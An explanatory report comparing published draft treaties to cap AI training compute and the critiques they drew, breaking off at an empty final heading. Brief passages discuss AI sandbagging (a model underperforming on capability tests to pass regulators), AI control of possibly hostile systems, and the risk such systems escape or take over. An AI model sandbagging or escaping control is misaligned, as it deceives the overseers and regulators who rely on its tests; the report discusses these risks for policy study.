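# How Governments, Scholars and AI Developers Received Draft Treaties to Cap AI Training Compute

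## What the published drafts would do

A compute cap is a legal limit on the amount of computation anyone may use to train one AI model. Since 2023, researchers and campaign groups have published several draft international agreements built around such a cap, in the hope that governments would adopt them. The drafters worry about artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost every mental task. They think nobody yet knows how to control such a system, and that competing companies and countries may build it anyway. A cap would keep all of them below the scale of training at which the drafters fear the danger could begin. The main texts are a treaty draft from November 2023, a plan called A Narrow Path by the campaign group ControlAI, and an agreement published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organization in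 California.

### Why the drafters chose compute

Training an AI model takes an enormous number of small calculations, which adjust the model's internal settings to improve its output. Each calculation, such as multiplying two numbers, is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a model's training compute is the total number of them. These totals are so large that they are usually written as powers of ten, where adding one to the exponent means ten times as much compute. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

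Training compute is a proxy for a model's abilities, which are harder to measure. In the MIRI text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write that they would rather limit models by their abilities, but that nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before it is trained. Compute allows a rough estimate in advance because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed the proposals published since 2023 and found that most set their thresholds in training compute.

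Compute also needs hardware that people can find and count. Scholefield and colleagues, quoting earlier research on compute governance, call computing power "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable." Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates around 90 percent of the most advanced processors inside them, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines needed to produce those processors. One Nvidia H100, a standard data-center chip, draws 700 watts, about as much as an average American home. A data center with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much electricity as a small city, and its transmission lines are visible in satellite images. Nobody has a comparable way to measure the quality of a model's training data or the merits of its design.

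The EU AI Act and President Biden's 2023 executive order had already set compute thresholds, but neither banned models that exceeded them. The Act classes general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk, which brings extra duties, and the order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. Scholefield and colleagues observe that international proposals generally set lower thresholds.

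A compute cap limits the total number of operations used in training, whereas hardware rules limit speed, measured in operations per second (FLOP/s). A treaty needs both, because a slow machine will reach the cap if it runs for long enough. The H100, which performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, has become the standard for measuring speed. An H100-equivalent is any amount of hardware, of any make, with that much computing power.

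### The 2023 treaty draft

Andrea Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, and Akash Wasil wrote the oldest of the three texts, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023). Its core is a treaty of fourteen articles, most a few sentences long.

The treaty has two thresholds. Above the Moratorium Threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, states would forbid anyone, civilian or military, to develop, deploy, transfer, possess or use an AI system. This ban would cover models that already exist, since the text makes no exception for them. Between 10²⁴ and a lower Danger Threshold of 10²¹ FLOP, developers could continue if they showed they were following safeguards such as third-party audits, information security rules and risk assessments. Scholefield and colleagues list the draft under 10²¹, the threshold for regulation rather than for the ban. A separate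 clause prohibits human-level AI and superintelligence regardless of how much compute went into them. The parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the thresholds, which the drafters expected to fall as better algorithms reduced the compute needed to train dangerous systems.

Each state would also write an emergency response plan and rehearse it regularly to prove that the state can detect a dangerous training run and stop it before or immediately after it crosses the Moratorium Threshold. The plan would also have to cover a dangerous model already in circulation, for example by cutting off customers' online access to it. An international hotline would connect national leaders, and states would have to protect whistleblowers.

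Miotti and Wasil took principles from the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons and the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention. Like the chemical weapons treaty, their draft lets a state withdraw if "extraordinary events" have jeopardized its supreme interests. Withdrawal under the draft takes effect after six months. They also drew on Tolga Bilge's 2023 blueprint, the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, which would have reserved training above 10²³ FLOP for a joint international laboratory and prohibited all training above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

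The draft has few enforcement provisions and no schedule of penalties, and it deliberately leaves much to later talks. States would report the amount and location of their own large concentrations of advanced hardware. They would negotiate in good faith over a procedure for independent investigators and an international agency to verify compliance and adjust the thresholds. They would also report anyone suspected of building highly dangerous AI to the UN Security Council and settle disputes with each other peacefully. The agency could lift the moratorium if it had compelling evidence that it could build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence safely. The treaty would take effect 60 days after the second ratification.

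### A Narrow Path

Miotti also wrote *A Narrow Path* (2024), with Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport. They assume that AI carries a risk of extinction and ask what response would remove that risk for at least 20 years. Their program of policies has three phases and includes an international system.

In Phase 0, Safety, individual countries would immediately introduce laws and institutions. According to *A Narrow Path*, these should prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years if governments carry them out properly. Phase 1, Stability, adds international institutions so that rivalry between states or a secret project by one of them does not undo the national controls. Phase 2, Flourishing, begins once that system is stable. Scientists would then develop reliable ways to measure and predict what an AI system can do, which the paper calls a science and metrology of intelligence,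 along with methods for designing systems that are safe from the outset.

ControlAI's separate brief for governments, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, gives figures for its national proposals. It would turn several countries' AI safety institutes into independent regulators with the power to issue licenses. Developers would need a training license for any model above 10²⁵ FLOP and would have to submit plans for reducing risk, including a procedure for shutting the system down. Cloud providers and data centers would need a compute license above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, roughly the speed of 100 H100s on 16-bit numbers. A site running continuously at that speed would take just over three years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. Compute licensees would have to track their hardware and know who their customers are. Products built on licensed models would need an application license, which would be approved automatically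 if the product added no significant new capability.

The brief would prohibit certain capabilities in models of any size, but it sets no absolute ceiling in FLOP. It would ban AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks, can escape its designated environment, or improves other AI systems, along with any AI whose developer cannot make a robust argument that it is safe. The regulator could withdraw a violator's licenses, delete its systems and pursue it under criminal law.

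### The MIRI agreement

The MIRI agreement is far longer than the 2023 draft and includes commentary on most articles and a discussion of historical precedent. Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta of MIRI's Technical Governance Team wrote it. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has another version, titled *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. The drafters call their numbers best guesses in both versions.

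The United States and China would run the system. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months, so they make both countries the founding members of an Executive Council that acts only by consensus. Under the council, a Coalition Technical Body would track chips, approve training runs and propose changes to the limits. Its director could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

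**Training.** No one could train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what DeepSeek-V3 took. The draft sets the limit this low because nobody knows at what scale danger begins, and to leave a margin for better algorithms. Models from before the agreement could stay in use. As of mid-2025, between 50 and 100 of them had exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP. Because many of these had been released openly and could not be recalled, the agreement also limits further training of existing models, which it calls post-training, to 10²³ FLOP.

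A developer planning a training run between 10²² FLOP and the ceiling would first have to report it and hand over the code, the data and an estimate of the total compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only techniques from an official whitelist. Runs below 10²² FLOP would not need permission. The technical body could grant exceptions, even above the ceiling, for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

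MIRI's agreement also counts operations differently from Miotti and Wasil's 2023 draft, although both set their ban at 10²⁴ FLOP. That draft defines a FLOP as an operation on 32-bit numbers. MIRI's agreement converts operations to their 16-bit equivalent, or uses the unconverted total if that is higher, to stop developers from lowering the count by changing number formats.

**Chips.** Any set of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so nearly all hobbyists would stay below the limit. The limit also fits the training thresholds, because someone with 16 unmonitored H100s would need 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP but two years to reach 10²⁴. These times rest on the draft's assumption that half of the chips' capacity is used, which gives about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second with 8-bit numbers.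 An H100 works about half as fast with 16-bit numbers.

States would have 120 days to locate these clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit a register of them. Large data centers could stay where they are and remain privately owned, but owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a bigger facility and use them remotely. Inspectors would then check continuously that the chips were running existing models and not training new ones. They could use cameras and power measurements, or rerun a sample of the declared work to verify it. Where these checks were not enough, the chips would have to be switched off. The coalition would track new chips from the factory to their final facility.

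**Research.** If the agreement limited only training compute, developers could still find ways to train more capable AI with the same amount. It therefore also restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread over many small sites, and on the design and manufacture of more efficient AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would not be restricted. To check compliance, the United States and China could interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in high-risk organizations. The authors consider this feasible because they estimate that the leading AI companies had only about 5,000 technical staff.

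To enforce the agreement, the council could demand more monitoring, require a state to give up hardware or call for sanctions. The text also allows what it calls Protective Actions, which include sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centers. A state could take them if it had credible evidence that someone, inside or outside the agreement, was working toward superintelligence. The text makes them a last resort, requires the acting state to explain its purpose publicly and say when it will stop, and bars the other parties from retaliating.

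The agreement has no end date. A state could leave on 12 months' notice, but it would have to remove or disable its large chip clusters before leaving and could still face Protective Actions afterward. The authors suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) has a record of success over years, there is a consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls against misuse are in place. They leave the exact terms open.

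An appendix sketches how governments might get there, in six stages. The authors present it as a hypothetical scenario and not as a recommendation.

1. The United States and China issue a joint declaration, which includes a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin to track chips.
2. They open secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential reports on their most consequential AI systems every year, and notify each other before major training runs.
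3. They negotiate the limits themselves and test the methods of inspection on each other.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Governments use the time to work on alignment and on the economic and political problems that superintelligence would bring.
6. Superintelligence follows, under the safeguards developed in the meantime.

The table sets the three texts side by side.

| | 2023 treaty draft | A Narrow Path | MIRI agreement |
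|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | Miotti and Wasil | Miotti, Bilge, Kasten and Newport, for ControlAI | Scher and colleagues, for MIRI |
| Date | November 2023 | 2024 | November 2025 |
| Threshold | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP; safeguards above 10²¹ | License above 10²⁵ FLOP, according to the separate brief by ControlAI | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10²³ for further training of existing models; approval and monitoring above 10²² |
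| Verifier | States report their own hardware; an agency still to be negotiated | National regulators, then an international oversight system | Coalition Technical Body, with separate American and Chinese verification |
| Penalty | None fixed; suspected cases go to the UN Security Council | Loss of license, deletion of systems, prosecution, according to the same brief | Sanctions, surrender of hardware and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes |
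| Exit condition | Compelling evidence that the agency can build and deploy such AI safely | No fixed test; at least 20 years without superintelligence, then development on a new scientific footing | Proven alignment methods and controls on misuse, terms open |

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario AI 2027, published a rival proposal called Plan A in *AI 2040*. *AI 2040* recommends that the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The two countries would keep developing AI, but slowly and in coordination, and each would audit the sites that hold nearly all of the other's chips. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the audits would cover sites with at least 98.5 percent of China's chips.

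### What the MIRI authors concede

Scher and colleagues list the drawbacks of their own agreement. It would mean forgoing useful AI capabilities and giving up the United States' technological lead. Inspections might expose sensitive information, and industry and financial markets would bear costs. An authoritarian government could also use the systems for tracking chips and researchers. They accept these drawbacks because they think a race to superintelligence is worse. On the authoritarian risk, they argue that the race itself could leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology. They call restrictions on research "controversial and normally a bad idea," but see no way to avoid them.

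The drafters also admit that a more severe plan would be safer in one respect. Their agreement leaves AI chips in existence, so a country that defied it could start training quickly, whereas a country that first had to rebuild a dismantled chip industry might need a decade or more. The agreement also assumes that progress comes mainly from large training runs. Developers have begun to get better results by using more computation when a model is run, a practice known as inference scaling, which a cap on training does not limit. In late 2025 the drafters believed that the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then, but that delay could make it insufficient.

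They did not expect governments to adopt the treaty. They wrote that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough about superintelligence to halt AI development, and that the political will for such an agreement did not exist. They offered the text as an end goal for policy that negotiators could use if that changed.

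## Early responses to the 2023 treaty draft and A Narrow Path

The first critics of the 2023 treaty draft and A Narrow Path were mostly people who already took the dangers of AI seriously. A few forum users commented on the treaty draft, and a 2025 research hackathon asked participants to look for weaknesses in A Narrow Path. Few people wrote about either text at length, but the early critics raised two questions that later drafters also faced: whether anyone should be allowed to exceed the cap, and why a government would agree to stay below it.

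### A consortium exempt from the cap

In October 2023, a month before the treaty draft appeared, Miotti and different co-authors published two papers that proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which the treaty draft defines as AI that performs at a human level across a wide variety of intellectual tasks. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, suggested that member states ban advanced AI development everywhere in the world except at the consortium. The members would jointly support the consortium and share the benefits among themselves. Companies could still develop narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks. The paper leaves aside whether governments would accept such a ban and what laws they would need to enforce it.

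*Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) described MAGIC as working in closed facilities on an isolated network, with security clearances for staff and regular tests for vulnerabilities. Its researchers would study how to control very powerful AI. Because the compute cap would hold everyone else back, they could do this without racing anyone. New development would follow once world leaders and AI experts had decided it was safe and beneficial.

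Wasil then posted the treaty text online as *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* and invited others to strengthen it and describe the compute limits in more detail. One commenter noticed that the treaty does not mention MAGIC and argued that it never should. The commenter reasoned that a cap is justified because nobody knows how to build AGI safely, and saw no reason why an international body would know better than OpenAI or the US military. In the commenter's view, if the cap is so low that exceeding it is certainly harmless, states will want to exceed it for their own critical projects. If it is high enough that nobody can be sure exceeding it is harmless, MAGIC cannot safely exceed it either, however good its security. The commenter also thought that people could accept a limit with no exceptions, even for national security or a cure for cancer, but not one that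 a favored group may ignore.

This is a good argument against letting MAGIC train whatever it likes. It is less convincing against having a single exempt body, because it leaves out how the developer's conduct affects the safety of a training run. A developer can lower the risk by testing each model thoroughly before training a bigger one, and a company with a rival close behind has a reason to cut the testing short. MAGIC would have no rivals and would make fewer attempts. If ten developers each ran an independent 1 percent risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 10 percent. Strict security might not contain a superintelligence, but it would make a model harder to steal, which matters because the treaty's preamble names human misuse as a danger alongside loss of control.

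The commenter is right if the risk stays high however careful the developer is, because a monopoly would then only postpone the disaster. *Taking control* argues that the consortium would be free of racing pressure, which is a reason to expect less risk but doesn't show that the risk would be low.

The commenter's political point is also open to doubt. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes five countries as nuclear-weapon states and bars its other members from acquiring nuclear weapons, yet nearly every country has joined it. States have evidently been willing to sign a rule that exempts a favored group, although many resent it, and the exemption for MAGIC would at least go to a body that belongs to all its members.

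The treaty is also less strict than the commenter supposed. In the introduction to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) call a MAGIC-style international body a promising proposal, though their ban makes no exception for one. But Article VI directs the future agency to research highly powerful AI and lets it lift the moratorium if there is compelling evidence of safety. The article does not explain how the agency could get that evidence without training anything above the cap. Theory and small models might be enough. If not, the agency would have a strong case for an exemption, and the text leaves negotiators free to grant one.

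Neither Miotti nor Wasil appears to have answered the comment. Miotti kept the idea of a joint project in A Narrow Path, whose Phase 1 includes an international one called GUARD. The MIRI agreement bases exceptions more on a model's purpose than on who trains it. This avoids part of the commenter's dilemma, because a large model for driving cars may be harmless even if a general-purpose model of the same size is not.

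### The duty to share benefits

Another comment concerned Article VII, in which each state promises to work in good faith toward spreading the benefits of safe AI around the world. The commenter suspected that this would make certain countries less likely to sign, but was unsure and did not say which ones or why.

The article commits the United States to very little. It sets no sum, deadline or mechanism, and a government could probably comply by attending some meetings. But the United States had most of the leading AI companies and therefore the most to share, so its government might still fear that other countries would turn a general promise into demands for money or technology.

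For a country without an AI industry, Article VII is one of the treaty's few attractions. Such a country would give up the chance to build frontier AI and would want something besides safety in return. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly promised help with civilian nuclear technology to states that renounced the bomb. Deleting Article VII would probably lose more signatures than it gained. A better objection is that the article promises to distribute the benefits globally, so countries could expect them without signing. Hausenloy and colleagues would share MAGIC's benefits only among its signatories, which gives governments a reason to join.

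The same commenter pointed out that the treaty obliges states to report "large concentrations" of advanced hardware without saying what counts as large, so a state could honestly report nothing. The MIRI agreement later set a threshold of more than 16 H100s. The commenter also asked what Article IX, a promise to negotiate an end to the AI arms race, would involve in practice. The article's wording closely follows Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the nuclear powers that made that promise still have their weapons more than fifty years later.

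The forum post *What exactly would an international AI treaty say* offers one defense of vague drafting, which is that governments can settle the details once they start talking. It treats the exact rules as less important than whether the world faces a shared danger and whether states could verify and enforce an agreement. This seems right as advice to diplomats, but it is a weaker defense of a treaty that needs only two ratifications to take effect and whose compliance checks begin with reports it doesn't define. Miotti and Wasil have left the wording of all three articles unchanged.

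### The red-teaming sprint

In June 2025, Apart Research, which runs short research hackathons on AI safety, held one with ControlAI on A Narrow Path. Participants were asked to red-team the plan by looking for its weak points. They concentrated on Phase 0, the plan's national measures, and submitted their work to reviewers. Two of the projects are publicly documented.

Gideon Daniel Giftson T reviewed all six policies in *A Narrow Path* in a submission dated the day after the sprint began. According to the summary in Longterm Wiki's *Red Teaming A Narrow Path*, Giftson corrected vague definitions and found the policies on AI capabilities technically unsound. Giftson also thought the licensing system was inequitable, and objected that the plan made no provision for rare and extreme events and gave states too little incentive to sign. Giftson wanted oversight to begin with chip manufacturing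 and called for a moratorium on general AI systems until the tools for analyzing them had caught up. Even with these changes, Giftson did not think the plan could guarantee 20 years without superintelligence.

The reviewer called the analysis thoughtful and singled out its points about the lack of incentives to join and about sandbagging, where a model performs worse on a test than it could. Sandbagging is a serious difficulty for a ban on capabilities, because a regulator has to test for them and a sandbagging model would pass.

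### A Narrow Path in China

A second participant asked what would happen to the plan if China signed it, and later turned the project into an essay with funding from Apart. The essay assumed that China had agreed and looked for where compliance could then fail.

A Narrow Path calls for national regulators with "adequate independence from political decision-making" and gives them great power, including, in extreme cases, the power to dissolve a company and auction its assets. The essay first argued that no Chinese agency could use such powers freely, because central leaders, local officials and the companies themselves would all put pressure on it. It said the likely result was regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve political or industry interests instead of enforcing its rules. In the essay's scenario, the regulator starts out honest but then tolerates occasional underreported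 training runs and rigged tests, until a company is well on its way to superintelligence.

The evidence for this is weaker than the argument. One example was China's attempt to regulate its electricity industry independently. The government set up a regulator in 2003, but the state planning agency kept control over prices and new power plants, and in 2013 the government merged the regulator into its energy administration. This is a fair example of an agency without real independence, though the power it lacked stayed with another part of the state, not with the companies.

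The essay's other example was Ant Group, the financial technology company founded by Jack Ma. In 2020 the authorities halted its stock market listing at the last minute, which the essay attributed to central leaders' alarm at Ma's public criticism of financial regulation. If so, the case shows that politicians can direct a Chinese regulator. But they directed it against one of the country's most powerful private companies, which is close to the opposite of capture by industry. Leaders who wanted to enforce a compute cap could act just as abruptly against an AI company.

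*The State of AI Safety in China* (2025), a report that the essay quotes, is more relevant. It describes enforcement by the country's two main AI regulators as "selective and uneven" and driven by campaigns. The essay has two versions. One presents regulatory capture as normal in China, while the other says only that regulators can come under this kind of pressure. The examples support the milder claim.

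They also suggest that the regulator's independence is the wrong concern. Control over the regulator helps China's leaders comply if they want to, but if they don't, no domestic agency will stop them, and other countries need a way to find out. The objection therefore applies much more strongly to A Narrow Path, which relies heavily on national regulators, than to the MIRI agreement, which would put both American and Chinese inspectors on site.

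The essay proposed asking for competence, transparency and outside checks instead of independence. Its model was China's civil nuclear industry. Two Chinese bodies, the China Atomic Energy Authority and the National Nuclear Safety Administration, oversee the industry from within Party-led ministries, and the International Atomic Energy Agency also carries out inspections. This shows that China can accept foreign inspectors without changing its political system, but it is a weaker precedent than the essay suggests. As a recognized nuclear-weapon state, China accepts these inspections voluntarily, chooses which civilian sites to offer and keeps its military sites closed. A compute cap with the same arrangement would be nearly useless, because a government could exceed the cap at a site it had not offered for inspection.

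Even a willing central government would depend on local officials, whose careers benefit from growth and investment. This was the essay's best-supported point. During the national campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong underreported emissions, disabled air quality monitors and delayed enforcement to protect their industries. This changed only when Beijing sent its own inspection teams. The essay warned that provinces might protect a prized AI company in the same way, and named iFlytek, a speech recognition company in Anhui, as a local champion. It proposed central supervision, along with training and equipment from abroad that would let foreigners observe local practice without openly accusing anyone.

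The comparison works better for small sites than for large ones. A province could hardly hide a very large data center from Beijing, but a friendly local official could easily overlook a cluster of 100 H100s, whose chips draw only about 70 kilowatts. ControlAI would start to require a license at roughly that cluster size.

The essay also described a hypothetical company that trains pieces of a model on local and smuggled chips, keeps each piece below the threshold, passes its audit and then merges them. If the pieces belong to one training run, spreading them over several sites does not reduce the total operations, so the company would still break the rule and would have to hide that the sites were connected. If they are separate models, the company would have to combine them into something far more capable, and the essay gave no example of anyone doing this with frontier models.

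The essay cited the retailer Pinduoduo, whose apps exploited weaknesses in Android phones to collect user data and interfere with competitors, as evidence that Chinese companies would try to evade the rules. The case shows that one company had poor internal controls, but it does not show that the problem is worse in China. Volkswagen programmed its cars to cheat on emissions tests despite having the compliance systems expected of a large German company. To make evasion harder, the essay suggested using the Party committees that already exist inside Chinese technology companies, if their members cared about AI safety.

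The last danger the essay raised was that China would comply while it depended on foreign chips and lose interest once it could make its own. The essay acknowledged that the United States, which is less dependent, already has this temptation. It noted that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty when their interests changed. A Narrow Path addresses defection only in Phase 1, but the essay called for incentives from the beginning. These would include trade restrictions for countries that stayed out or broke the rules. Countries that complied would get access to advanced chips, leading roles in GUARD and an early promise to share the benefits of AGI.

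This is the most useful result of the sprint, partly because Giftson and the reviewer shared the concern. It also conflicts with the forum comment on Article VII, whose writer worried that a promise to share benefits would keep countries out. The essay suggested that a treaty might not hold together without one. It did not conclude that a deal with China was hopeless, and it suggested that the United States and the leading AI companies might be the bigger obstacle.

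The early responses were a few forum comments, some hackathon projects and an essay. ControlAI had helped to organize the hackathon. Nobody peer-reviewed the objections or tested them on officials who would have to run such a system. Two of the plan's four authors, Tolga Bilge and Dave Kasten, heard the criticism and gave feedback on the China project and on a draft of the essay, but there is no sign that ControlAI changed A Narrow Path in response. ControlAI's brief for governments also asks for independent regulators, and much of its later effort went into winning over legislators.

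## Safety researchers on the MIRI agreement

The MIRI agreement set off a longer argument than either of the earlier texts, mostly among people who already believed that superintelligence could kill everyone. Scher and colleagues thanked Daniel Kokotajlo, among others, for comments on their drafts. His group, the AI Futures Project, later published Plan A. MIRI and supporters of Plan A both want the US and Chinese governments to take joint control of the chips used for AI. MIRI would use that control to halt development, whereas supporters of Plan A would let it continue slowly, partly because they want better AI systems to help with safety research.

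Much of the dispute took place in forum comments, first under MIRI's announcement in November 2025 and again after Plan A came out in July 2026. The commenters included MIRI's drafters and at least one Plan A author.

### What Plan A would do with the time

The Planned Obsolescence blog post *Total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A as basically an arms control deal. It would begin with a pause of about a year, after which developers would resume training more capable models under supervision. After roughly five years, they would have AI that could do nearly all white-collar work as well as the best human experts. They would build superintelligence only once they were highly confident they could align it, which takes another five years in the published scenario.

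In its middle years, Plan A relies on AI control, a set of methods for getting useful work out of an AI system that might be hostile. Developers restrict what the system can reach, check its work and test beforehand whether it could cause a disaster if it tried. Developers would put a system that passed to work on alignment. If that work failed, the plan's supporters would turn to slower options, such as finding ways to raise human intelligence.

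The AI Futures Project calls the long halt Plan S. The version it prefers would stop AI progress for at least three to five years and then resume it much more slowly than Plan A would.

### Alignment research under a research ban

A critic commenting on MIRI's announcement called it a mistake to ban AI research, because the ban would also slow alignment research. The critic argued that alignment researchers need not only time but also money, talented people, plenty of chips, and capable models to experiment on and use as assistants. Researchers might achieve more in one year with all of these than in several years without them. The critic wanted MIRI to be clearer about how much it valued extra time by itself, compared with extra time with smart AI to help researchers.

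Scher and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They doubt that AI can be trusted to do the alignment work. The first human-level systems may not be good enough to solve the problem quickly, and more capable ones are more dangerous to build. The systems would also have to be either already aligned or controlled well enough for people to get honest work out of them, and they think both are unlikely.

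A defender of the agreement gave the critic a more practical answer. If a team of safety researchers at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, needed more computing power for experiments, the defender said, it could apply to the governing body, which would have independent researchers check the request and then provide a data center. The agreement allows something like this. Its technical body can grant exceptions for safety evaluations, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) mentions training runs for narrow safety purposes. Researchers could also keep studying models from before the halt.

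Alignment research could therefore continue, though perhaps not as fast as the critic wants. Either the American or the Chinese government could veto an exemption. Alignment methods are also hard to separate from methods that make AI more capable. For example, safety researchers helped develop the technique of training models on people's ratings of their answers, which also helped make chatbots good enough to sell. Under the MIRI agreement, officials would have to decide whether each new method of this kind would make AI too capable to be allowed. The defender admitted that Plan A is designed to make room for such work, whereas MIRI treats it as an exception.

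The objection stands, though the size of the loss is uncertain. It depends on whether an AI system can be clever enough to do the hard parts of alignment research and still weak enough to control. One supporter of Plan A thought this plausible even for moderately superhuman systems, at least in some domains, but was not confident. A commenter on the other side replied in 2026 that the bottlenecks in alignment research were not things AI was good at or soon would be. Supporters of Plan A were also trying to survey researchers they respected on how much each additional year of preparation would improve the odds. The survey would only collect opinions, but it could show whether both sides expect the tenth year to be worth much less than the first.

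If Plan A's supporters are wrong about control, a system they thought was safe could escape or take over. That is worse than waiting longer than necessary for a solution, which is what happens if MIRI is wrong about AI assistants. This difference would be a strong argument for the halt if governments could be relied on to keep it going.

### How long a halt could last

A supporter of Plan A rejected a long halt mainly because agreements of this sort had often broken down in wargames that the supporter and colleagues had run. In these exercises, people play governments and companies. The supporter did not say how many games they had run or why the agreements failed, and another commenter asked for details. Wargames also compress years into hours, and players who break a treaty don't face the real consequences.

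Real treaties have often lasted longer. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, and only North Korea has left it. The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles lasted 32 years before the United States withdrew, citing Russian violations. But a government that left either treaty could not expect to gain a decisive advantage over every rival, and some governments might expect that from superintelligence. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement might fail because of countries outside it or a member's secret project.

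In 2026 one of Plan A's authors estimated a 35 to 40 percent risk that the deal would fail within five years, with a wide margin of error. About half of that was the risk that the deal would dissolve, and half that it would survive but work badly. If the yearly risk were constant, it would be about 9 percent, and the chance of failure would reach about 60 percent after ten years and 85 percent after twenty. At that rate, a halt of several decades would very likely fail, and Plan A probably would too, since its scenario needs ten years of cooperation. But the yearly risk might fall as governments got used to the arrangement, or rise as they forgot why they had agreed to it.

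If both deals are likely to fail, the state of the world when they do matters a great deal. The same author argued that if Plan A collapsed after three years, researchers would already have used better AI to make progress on alignment and to help governments make better decisions. A halt that collapsed after three years would have gained time but not nearly as much useful work. The author also guessed that a halt would be more likely to collapse, because advanced AI could help develop technology that keeps a deal stable, but was unsure because AI progress could also be destabilizing.

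The research group Forethought raised the opposite worry. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, which it published in July 2026, argues that Plan A would let computing power build up, so that AI would advance even faster if the deal failed. A country that broke the deal could have millions of AI systems as able as human experts, and other countries might have only days to destroy its data centers. The MIRI agreement would also leave chips in existence, but its council could limit how many new ones were made each year. The chips would also be running older models, so a country that broke the agreement would have to make more progress before it had dangerous AI.

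A collapse would therefore probably be less sudden after a halt, but researchers would probably be better prepared for it after Plan A. Which matters more again depends on how useful AI would have been for alignment.

Another argument for the halt is that "train nothing new" is an obvious place for rivals to stop. Once they agree to go further, no later stopping point is as obvious, and each side can ask for one more step.

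The MIRI agreement would also discourage countries from leaving by allowing only members to own large numbers of AI chips or buy chipmaking equipment. The commentary on the agreement suggests stronger measures that negotiators could add. The United States and China could each install a switch that could permanently disable the other's chips, or require chips to have regular approval from several countries to keep running. They could also move important data centers to third countries, which could seize them if the owner left the agreement. These measures would make a halt last longer, but a government would have to give its rival the power to shut down part of its economy. The supporter of Plan A who described the wargames strongly favored making it harder to leave, and Plan A could use the same measures.

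### Who decides which research is dangerous

The agreement would restrict research that would "significantly" raise the capabilities of general-purpose AI or "dramatically" cut the computing power needed to build it, but it doesn't define either word. A division of the technical body, with a representative from every member country, would sort restricted research into two classes, Controlled and Banned. Scientists could continue Controlled research if they let officials monitor and review it. Conducting, funding, teaching or publishing Banned research would be illegal. The division could change the definitions and move research from one class to the other.

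One reader described the agreement's research ban as a committee that decides what counts as research on artificial general intelligence and then bans it. The reader was glad to see a serious attempt at a ban and had no better idea. One of MIRI's drafters replied that the team had no good answers about the details and might spend a couple of months working on them. MIRI still described the same broad categories in May 2026.

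Leaving the details to a committee is not unusual, since a fixed list would soon be out of date. Scher and colleagues point to the American law of 1946 that made information about atomic weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, unless officials released it. But those officials knew roughly how a bomb worked, while an AI committee would have to predict which ideas would matter. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in a paper mainly about machine translation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the computing power needed for a given result about sevenfold. A committee in 2017 could easily have classed it as research on a particular application, which the agreement permits.

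The committee could also make the opposite mistake and ban harmless work, though scientists could ask it for a ruling before they started. The objection is still largely right, and the drafter concedes it in reply, because a law that punishes people for publishing an idea needs a clearer boundary than this one has.

Supporters of Plan A also distrust a single committee, for a different reason. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* argues that safety decisions need very detailed technical analysis, and that a closed regulatory body would struggle to have enough expertise. The post prefers open science, companies that test one another's systems, and a large community of outside auditors, and suggests this might be worth giving up several years of slowdown. The MIRI agreement instead forbids publication of the most sensitive research and keeps the details of official model tests secret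 by default.

Open scrutiny would probably lead to better decisions, but Plan A also requires regulators to get more decisions right. MIRI's committee could refuse anything doubtful, and the usual harm would be the loss or delay of a useful discovery. Plan A's regulators would have to judge repeatedly whether a more powerful model was safe, and they could not always refuse without turning the plan into a halt. One commenter made much the same point in 2026 and thought Plan A would work only with surprisingly good government.

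### What MIRI changed in its own text

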